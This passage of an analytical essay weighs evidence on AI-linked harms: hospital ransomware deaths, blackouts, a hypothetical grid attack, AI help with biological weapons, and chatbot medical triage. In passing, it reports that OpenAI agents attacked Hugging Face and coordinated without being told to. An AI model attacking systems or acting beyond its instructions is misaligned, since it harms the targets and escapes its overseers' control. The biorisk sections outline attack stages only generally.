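The news reports are good evidence against the view that infrastructure failures usually spread from one sector to the next. They are weaker evidence against Perrow, because he was explaining rare disasters, and a few thousand incidents may include very few of those. Reporters can also miss a link between two failures, and the data are from before most organisations moved their computing to a few cloud companies. Van Eeten and colleagues conclude that their findings undermine the case for more intrusive public oversight. That seems too strong to me, because the case for oversight rests on the few cascades that nobody stops in time.

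Dependence on AI models is too new to appear in such data. Carey quotes Perrow's remark that nuclear power had not yet had enough time to "express" its dangers, and thinks much the same is true of AI.

Complexity also makes cascades harder for attackers to plan. Someone who wants to start one has to predict interactions that the system's own engineers did not foresee, and may easily cause a much smaller or larger effect than intended. Criminals seeking a ransom would mostly want to avoid that uncertainty, though a state at war might not care.

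### Deaths when hospitals lose their computers

The best evidence on how these failures affect people comes from ransomware attacks on hospitals. In the working-paper version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 such attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They linked the attacks to claims records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65.

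The researchers compared patients who were already in hospital when the attack began with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. They chose patients already in hospital because hospitals under attack send ambulances elsewhere, which changes their mix of patients and would make a simple comparison of death rates before and during the attack misleading. They then made the same comparison at hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked. If the difference was bigger at the attacked hospitals, the attack was the likely reason.

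The in-hospital death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, about 21% above the usual rate, though the result narrowly misses the conventional standard for statistical significance (P = 0.07). In a comparison with hospitals attacked later, the increase was 1.2 points, or 36%. These two estimates imply one extra death for every 83 to 130 patients in hospital at the time. In the 31 attacks that visibly disrupted care, the increase was between 1.28 and 1.87 points. The version published in 2026 puts the overall increase at 34 to 38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

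However, McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway. If so, the attacks shortened lives by less than the headline figure implies.

An attack on a hospital could kill patients by cutting staff off from records, scans and the machines that control drug doses. Revenue from outpatient imaging, a rough guide to how many scans a hospital can do, fell by 44% in the first week. During a 2022 attack, emergency nurses at a hospital in Washington state reportedly called 911 because they had more patients than they could handle.

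Neighbouring hospitals took in almost all the emergency patients who would have gone to the attacked one, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths there. But averages over many attacks and all illnesses can hide harm to people who need treatment within minutes. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of earlier research, cites a study of hospitals next to one under attack. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The study probably included very few such patients (one survivor in 22 would give 4.5%), so the size of the fall is uncertain.

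When a hospital is attacked, nearby hospitals can take its patients only if they are still working. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, and the hospitals diverted ambulances, cancelled operations and delayed cancer care. If AI allows criminals to attack more hospitals at once, deaths could rise faster than the number of attacks, because fewer nearby hospitals could take patients.

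A hospital can also lose a vital service because criminals attack its supplier. In June 2024 a ransomware gang attacked Synnovis, a company that does blood tests for NHS hospitals in south-east London. The hospitals could not match blood to patients as quickly as usual, so they used more type O, which most patients can safely receive. The NHS appealed for donors as a result. The two hospital trusts most affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

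Investigators can rarely show that a cyberattack was more than a contributing factor in the harm to a single patient. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a lawsuit over a baby born in Alabama during a 2019 attack. The suit claims that staff missed signs of distress because they could not see the monitor readings. After a 2020 attack in Düsseldorf, an ambulance had to take a woman to another city, and she died, but prosecutors could not show that the delay had killed her. Statistics from many hospitals avoid this problem, but researchers cannot tell from them which patients would have lived.

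None of this research concerns attacks that used AI. It shows how much harm follows once ransomware has shut down a hospital's computers, and that harm should be about the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the ransomware.

### Deaths in blackouts

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. Generators supplying the equivalent of 60% of Spain's demand dropped off the grid within five seconds, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), and trains, traffic lights, cash machines, phones and internet connections failed across the peninsula. The failure spread one way, from energy to other sectors, as van Eeten and colleagues describe. *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the ambulance services, reports that the next day the grid operator ruled out a cyberattack, and that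 a government report later found a technical cause.

Officials and journalists counted eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout. Researchers get higher figures by comparing all deaths in the following days with the number normally expected. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain over the next two days, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses Spain's routine monitoring and estimates 147 over three days, but its interval of −35 to 330 includes zero, so the rise could be due to chance.

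The two studies agree quite well on the total number of deaths but differ on which age groups were most affected. Konstantinoudis and Riou find the clearest rise among women aged 85 and over, while García-García and colleagues find it among people aged 65 to 84. Konstantinoudis and Riou also find no increase in Portugal, which lost power for about as long. The blackout probably killed more than the eight people in the official count, perhaps well over a hundred, but it is hard to say who they were or how they died.

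The number of deaths from a blackout seems to depend heavily on the weather and how long the power is out. Epidemiologists have estimated that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone, which has a sixth of Spain's population. When a winter storm cut off power to millions of Texans for several days in February 2021, the state counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. The storm would have killed some of these people even with the power on.

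### The $100 billion grid attack

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that an AI-assisted attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. It estimates that this would be about ten thousand times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record.

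A rough comparison supports this. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine totaled at most about 1.4 million customer-hours. A blackout affecting 100 million people for a week would total 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as many. Counting the people in each Ukrainian household would lower the ratio, but it would still be in the thousands.

Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published an older and more expensive scenario, *Business Blackout*, in 2015. In it, hackers destabilise parts of the grid and leave 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC without power, according to Insurance Journal. The estimated loss is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. The Council on Foreign Relations says the scenario assumes the hackers need to disable only 10% of the generators they target to cause a widespread blackout.

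The two estimates come to about $1,000 and $2,600 per person affected. Much of the difference is probably due to how long the power is out in each scenario and which indirect losses each estimate includes. Input-output models are least reliable for indirect losses.

Neither figure is evidence that such an attack is likely. GovAI started from the $100 billion and worked backwards to an attack that would cause it, while Lloyd's wanted to know what insurers might have to pay. Assuming that the power stays off for two weeks instead of one can double a scenario's cost, but the attackers would then have to prevent repairs for twice as long, so a high total can be a reason to think a scenario improbable.

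GovAI's summary gives no percentage for the probability. An attacker could physically damage equipment that is slow to replace, or start a cascading blackout and keep restarting it. GovAI found no single, narrow technical obstacle to either approach that AI might remove. The main difficulty is organisational, because the attacker would have to combine many skills in operations against dozens or even hundreds of targets. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but the prospect of retaliation seems to deter them outside a war, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk from them. An AI system that let much less skilled groups do it would probably be more dangerous in other ways first.

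I find this mostly convincing, though organisation may be a weaker barrier than it was. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together without anyone telling them to. They had a single target and didn't need to understand any machinery, so their task was much easier than sustaining a blackout across half a country. But the attack suggests that AI can supply some of the coordination as well as the technical skill.

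Past blackouts also offer some reassurance about what would follow. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several and found no significant civil unrest, and he points out that people can often reverse the damage from a cyberattack. Deaths are harder to estimate. If they rose in proportion to the number of people without power and the length of the outage, the Spanish estimate of 167 deaths would scale to roughly 6,000 for GovAI's blackout. Statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000. But deaths might not rise in proportion, because people would adapt over a week, which would lower the number, while hospitals would run out of fuel, which would raise it.

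GovAI thinks $10 billion attacks would be qualitatively easier as well as smaller, and may be a better guide to when AI companies should add safeguards. At the same cost per person, a $10 billion attack would leave about 10 million people, roughly the population of Portugal, without power for a week. That is still far beyond anything attackers have done to a grid. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States has so far avoided a large-scale breach, but that a senior energy official thinks the danger is growing because the grid is expanding, partly to power AI.

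## Biological weapons and outbreaks

One successful release of an infectious disease could do more harm than any attack on a power grid or a hospital, because the disease can keep spreading long after the attack, whereas a blackout ends when engineers restore the power.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no biological attack has yet happened with AI's help, so all the evidence concerns single steps towards one. The best evidence is a laboratory trial in which AI barely helped beginners, but the models it used are now more than a year old.

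### The stages between intent and epidemic

In general terms, someone who wanted to start an epidemic would have to get through five stages:

1. Planning: choose a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) and work out what the project needs.
2. Obtaining material: get the biological material, the equipment and a place to work.
3. Laboratory work: produce the pathogen.
4. Release: expose people to it.
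5. Transmission: those people infect enough others for the disease to keep spreading.

Chat models can help most with the first stage and with advice during the third. An attacker has little control over the fifth stage, which depends on the pathogen, people's immunity and how fast health authorities react.

Very few people have tried to carry out a biological attack, and fewer have made much progress. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killed 13 people with nerve gas, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The article adds that those who do rarely have the biological expertise and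 resources. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI will supply the expertise, because renting a powerful model "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

Some evidence suggests that violent or suspicious users are already asking AI models for help with weapons. The Irish Times reports that a July 2026 University of Cambridge study found Boko Haram militants had used several chat models, including to design explosives. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. Some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories, according to Enikos's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Laboratories also study pathogens for legitimate reasons, so a suspicious question is weak evidence of a weapons programme.

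### Tacit knowledge

Disagreements about AI and biological weapons are mostly about the third stage, particularly the role of tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to learn from text. A biologist can write down what temperature to keep cells at, but would find it much harder to describe how to tell at a glance that the cells are unhealthy. If success depends mainly on skills like that, a chat model trained on every textbook may not help a beginner much.

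Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that finding instructions was never the difficult part of making a biological weapon, since they have been published for decades. Biologists learn at the bench from someone more experienced, more like plumbers and surgeons than programmers. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that “tacit knowledge” groups together skills of very different difficulty. All three work at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats. They estimate that a supervised beginner can learn basic hand techniques in days, and that learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months. Learning to work out why an experiment failed in a way nobody has documented takes years, by their estimate. They accept that this last skill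 is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of students have learned.

This is a more useful way to divide the problem, although the number of biology graduates is weak evidence, because students have teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask, and someone working in secret may have none of these.

### The laboratory trial

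*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI can replace a teacher. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 77 chosen at random had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

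Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and researchers use it to carry genes into cells. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose the right materials from a long list. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

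The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the forecasts with the actual results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
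| Median forecast, all three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 40% and 30%. They may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner, which is roughly what we would expect if much of their skill is tacit.

So few people finished that the comparison between the groups is very imprecise. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chance of finishing by three-quarters or more than doubled it. If two more AI users had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% to 6.6%. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in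 molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial rules out the large effect that most forecasters expected. If AI had raised the success rate to 27%, about 21 of the 77 participants would have finished. Only four did, and chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

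Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. But other results also suggest that AI helps. AI users got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

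By the model's estimate, AI users are only 1.32 times as likely as people without AI to complete all three core tasks. Multiplying together the 1.4 for each task, as in the first section's worked example, would make them nearly three times as likely. One likely reason for the difference is that the same able people tend to succeed at every task, with or without AI.

The trial covered only part of one stage. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and let participants do the tasks separately. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether a novice could set up a laboratory or run a whole project, and none on release or transmission. But participants had only eight weeks of half-days, and a determined attacker could practise for a year.

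### Poor hands or poor advice

Newer chat models could make a big difference if participants failed because the models gave them bad advice, but would make little difference if participants lacked the manual skill for lab work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' chat logs and notebooks to find out in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with deciding which of the supplied pieces to join and by what method, a step that involves no hands-on work. The original analysis had counted 56 AI users as getting the materials right, but many of them had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

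If better advice had given all 60 AI users who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan despite poor advice were probably more capable than the rest. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, it is good evidence that bad advice kept some participants from succeeding. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

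Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, also partly blames the models, which he said would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong" (Hindustan Times, *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*).

Other findings also suggest that the difficulty lay in hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what a technique looks like. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less confident that it was useful, while the people who couldn't use it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

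The cell-growing result suggests that tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than some people assume. The researchers had expected this task to be difficult because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI succeeded. Most people failed to complete all three tasks, though five did so using only the internet.

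### Written plans, newer models and experts

AI helps beginners far more with computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the AI group beat experts on several sets.

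The novices often did worse with AI than the AI did alone. The Hindustan Times reports scores from the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about failed experiments. Leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55 to 61%. Novices who can't tell a good answer from a bad one seem to discard much of the model's knowledge. Their results may improve as they get used to AI, even if the models don't change.

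The same article says that Britain's AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write plans for making viruses and bacteria in a laboratory. So it is fairly well established that AI can help with written plans. But Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says that releasing a deadly pathogen takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Part of the difficulty, according to the article, is working out why an experiment failed and what to change, which a textbook alone can't teach.

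A small test suggests that newer models are still weak at planning laboratory research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug and genetics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria that the researchers based on the laboratories' actual decisions. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints improved their answers, so the models had much of the knowledge but failed to apply it. Gamow Labs, which ran the test, tried each model only once per task, and none of the research was about making pathogens.

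A new laboratory trial would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one with 2026 models. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. They are difficult to run. A researcher who helped run the 2025 trial writes for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of concentrated work, and that AI companies released four leading models while it was running. He proposes repeating such trials about every six months.

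He also points out that the trial tested only novices. Nobody has run a comparable trial on whether AI helps expert teams design something new. Such a trial would be harder to organise because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the researchers would have to ensure the work itself was safe.

### The developers' thresholds

AI companies can't wait for trials like these before each release, so they set levels of biological capability at which they add safeguards. OpenAI calls a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help beginners who have some basic training to produce a biological or chemical threat (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*). As a precaution, OpenAI began treating its leading models as High in July 2025. It had not shown that they could give novices this help, but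 it could no longer rule it out.

Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a published report on the model's abilities and risks, treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. In its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still judged that the model fell short of CB-2.

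The June statement is consistent with the 2025 trial, which tested beginners on much older models. A well-resourced group would include trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and already have practical lab skills. It is reasonable to expect AI to help such people more than it helps beginners, but no public trial is available to check Anthropic's claim.

Outsiders rarely check any of these judgements. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, SecureBio has reviewed the unredacted biological and chemical part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and calls this the first external review of its kind. That report concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which is several models old, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own statements about the latest models.

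Companies add safeguards to models they treat as dangerous. According to the Irish Times, these include software that detects and blocks suspicious questions, account monitoring, and programmes that give vetted researchers fuller access. A real novice would therefore face an obstacle that Hong and colleagues deliberately removed. Strict filters also hinder useful research because, as Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told the newspaper, the questions that help someone make a weapon often also help make a vaccine.

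### Models that design biology

Biological design models are AI models that learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can propose a protein or a whole genome that has never existed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review of the research, treated these models and chat models, which can explain known science, as separate threats and found the evidence on both thin and often speculative.

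In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced that AI had helped to compose complete, working genomes. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Viruses of this kind don't infect people, and doctors hope to use them against bacteria that resist antibiotics. The result shows that a model can write a working genome, but designing a virus that spreads between people is a different problem, because such a virus would have to enter human cells, survive the immune system and pass from one person to another.

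A design model does not improve a beginner's laboratory skills. Someone still has to build and test each design, as the Stanford and Arc scientists did. So for now these models matter mainly to people who already have a good laboratory, and could help them make something worse than what occurs naturally. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is meant to capture something close to this risk, but it applies only to Anthropic's models.

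Enikos reports that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that chat models have a fairly limited effect on biological risk today, but that this could change as specialised models develop. According to the Hindustan Times, a relatively small specialised model, trained further on good biological data, can design some new viruses. A regulator looking for enormous training runs could miss such a model.

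Chat models and biological design tools may not stay separate for long. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes agents that combine both with laboratory robots. It says automated laboratories, which run experiments for customers, are removing the need for years of hands-on training. If so, automation could weaken the tacit-knowledge barrier more than better advice would. But these laboratories are businesses with staff and records, and they can refuse customers. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project, obtained biological materials for one or made a dangerous pathogen in unsupervised experiments.

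### Screening orders for DNA

Scientists usually order the DNA they need from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening applies at the second stage, obtaining material, and works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a chat model, a design model or a textbook.

DNA screening was voluntary for years. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes it a condition of federal research funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who takes federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that a federal standards agency has verified, and report suspicious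 orders. Machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory may only run jobs that the screening software has approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years.

The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, and NTI wants Congress to extend it to every supplier. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States.

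Biosecurity experts broadly welcomed the policy. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes companies will now screen all their customers, which would hinder skilled people working alone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would limit the damage from any epidemic, natural or deliberate.

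### What forecasters expect

Researchers have used surveys to estimate the chance of an engineered epidemic because nobody can measure it. In the 2025 paper *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% with both mandatory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models. The experts considered these two measures together, so the figure doesn't show how much screening would achieve alone.

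In the later survey, Parry and colleagues asked about a slightly wider class of outbreak, including any that caused $1 trillion in damage, and asked again after the laboratory trial. In both surveys, "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents.

| Survey | Assumption | Median risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 46 experts, 2025 | Baseline | 0.3% |
| | AI reaches several abilities | 1.5% |
| | The same, with screening and safeguards | 0.4% |
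| Parry and colleagues | Before the trial's results | 0.3% |
| | After the results | 0.2% |
| | A later trial finds 25% success with AI, 5% without | 0.7% |

AI has now reached the level the experts had in mind, at least on the virology test. That doesn't make 1.5% the current estimate, because the experts may have assumed that a model which beats virologists on a test would also greatly help a beginner in the lab, and the trial gave reasons to doubt that.

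Although these figures are low, an increase from 0.3% to 1.5% would still mean at least 1,200 more deaths a year on average, nearly all of them in the rare years when a catastrophe occurs. Answers also varied widely around the medians. In the later survey's first round, the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

Sceptics can argue from the trial that beginners fail even with a free laboratory, all the materials and no filters, and that a real attacker would have to get through several more stages. More worried experts can answer that the models often gave bad advice and have improved since. The trials don't support a forecast as strong as that of Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, who told The Irish Times in September that he expected a major shock in AI and biology within a year, possibly a large bioweapon incident. But the analysis of the chat logs does suggest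 that the 2025 result underestimates what AI can now do for a beginner.

Parry and colleagues' forecasters expect slow change. Their median prediction is that 7% of AI users would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in 2030. They say they would more than double their estimate of the risk if the true figure for current models turned out to be nearer 25%.

Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens would provide much less evidence about the risk. The chance of seeing none in 20 years is 94% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and still 74% if it is 1.5%.

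## Wrong medical advice at large scale

Wrong medical advice can harm anyone with a symptom and a phone, without the attacker, laboratory and good deal of luck that an engineered epidemic would need. Most bad answers do no harm, and the rest usually hurt one person at a time, so they rarely look like a disaster. They become a public-health problem because so many people ask health questions, a million a day in the first section's example.

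There are good figures on how many people ask AI models for medical advice and several careful tests of the answers, but very little evidence on what people do after reading them.

### How many people ask

In January 2026, more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about health care, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, about 200 million people, asked a health care question each week, and more than 40 million asked one every day. By July, OpenAI put the weekly number at more than 300 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026). About a third of adults use AI for health advice, according to a poll by the health research group KFF cited in HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026).

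These totals don't show how many questions are urgent. But if one in 1,000 of the people who ask each day had an emergency, ChatGPT would receive a million emergency questions in 25 days.

### A million emergency questions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot wrongly reassures 30% of those million people. Of these 300,000, 20% stay home because of the answer, and 5% of those who stay home come to harm:

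1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 3,000 people harmed.

The chatbot correctly warns the other 700,000. Of these, 10% seek care they would otherwise have skipped, and this saves 5% of them from harm:

1,000,000 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3,500 people saved.

So a chatbot that gets nearly a third of emergencies wrong still prevents slightly more harm than it causes. That result depends heavily on what people would have done without the chatbot. If only 5% of the people it warns would otherwise have skipped care, it saves 1,750 people but still harms 3,000. The same chatbot could therefore reduce harm overall where doctors are scarce, but increase it where people would otherwise have phoned a nurse.

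The calculation leaves out false alarms, which are less dangerous but probably far more common, because most people who ask about a symptom aren't seriously ill. False alarms cost money, fill waiting rooms and frighten people. Michael Foote, a cancer doctor in New York quoted by HealthDay, has had patients arrive in tears because a chatbot told them they had six to 12 months to live.

### The Oxford trial

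Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how ordinary people use chatbots for medical advice. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 British adults read descriptions of symptoms and imagined having them. Doctors wrote the ten cases, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

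The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

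People in the control group were better than chatbot users at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of getting one right. The trial detected no difference in how well the two groups chose what to do, which suggests that the chatbots of 2024 neither improved nor worsened people's decisions compared with an ordinary search. This result matters more for public health, because a person who calls an ambulance without knowing the diagnosis still gets treated.

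Much of the models' medical knowledge did not reach users. A relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73% of the chats, partly because people left out symptoms. Of 30 chats examined closely, 16 began with an incomplete description. People also struggled to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per chat, and only about a third of these were correct. Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, and the model correctly sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

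The usual safety tests would have missed these problems. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users got the matching case right. Simulated patients, played by another model, did better than real people, and their results barely predicted which cases real people would find hard.

OpenAI's published evidence for ChatGPT Health, the health section of its chatbot, has a similar gap. More than 260 doctors rated over 600,000 of the model's outputs during its development, but *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026) points out that no data on patients' outcomes have appeared. Such data matter because a patient can misread an answer that a doctor approved.

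The trial's participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain may describe symptoms better or worse than someone reading about them. The models tested are also two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users would do any better. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. A model that asked follow-up questions, as a doctor does, might draw out many of the missing symptoms.

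### Emergency triage by ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, days after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested its triage, or how well it judges how urgently someone needs care. They used 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The main result of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) was that ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The product ran on a small model, which the researchers recorded as "gpt-5-mini thinking".

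The 52% comes from only two medical situations, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes called ketoacidosis. The researchers wrote each situation with and without test results and ran every version, which gave 64 answers.

| Emergency | Answers that weren't urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

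Nearly all the failures are therefore about asthma, and the 16 versions of a case are so alike that they hardly count as separate evidence. ChatGPT Health never missed the four emergencies with unmistakable symptoms. The format was also artificial, because the model had to pick one of four letters and could not ask anything first. When it was wrong, it typically told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which is too slow but isn't the same as telling them to stay at home.

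The asthma failures still look like a real weakness. DHInsights (2026) reports that the model sometimes described the danger correctly in its written explanation but recommended waiting. In several answers, it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although the attack had lasted 12 hours despite repeated use of an inhaler.

In borderline cases, adding a sentence in which family or friends played down the symptoms raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3% to 13%. Race and sex had no statistically clear effect.

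The invented example gives a sense of how much the choice of headline matters. Only the error rate changes between these rows:

| Share wrongly reassured | Harmed | Saved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (all six emergencies in the test) | 1,700 | 4,150 | 2,450 fewer harmed |
| 30% (the original example) | 3,000 | 3,500 | 500 fewer harmed |
| 52% (asthma and ketoacidosis only) | 5,200 | 2,400 | 2,800 more harmed |

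Under these assumptions, the chatbot does net harm if it wrongly reassures more than a third of people. The true rate depends on which emergencies people ask about, so testing a few chosen cases cannot establish it.

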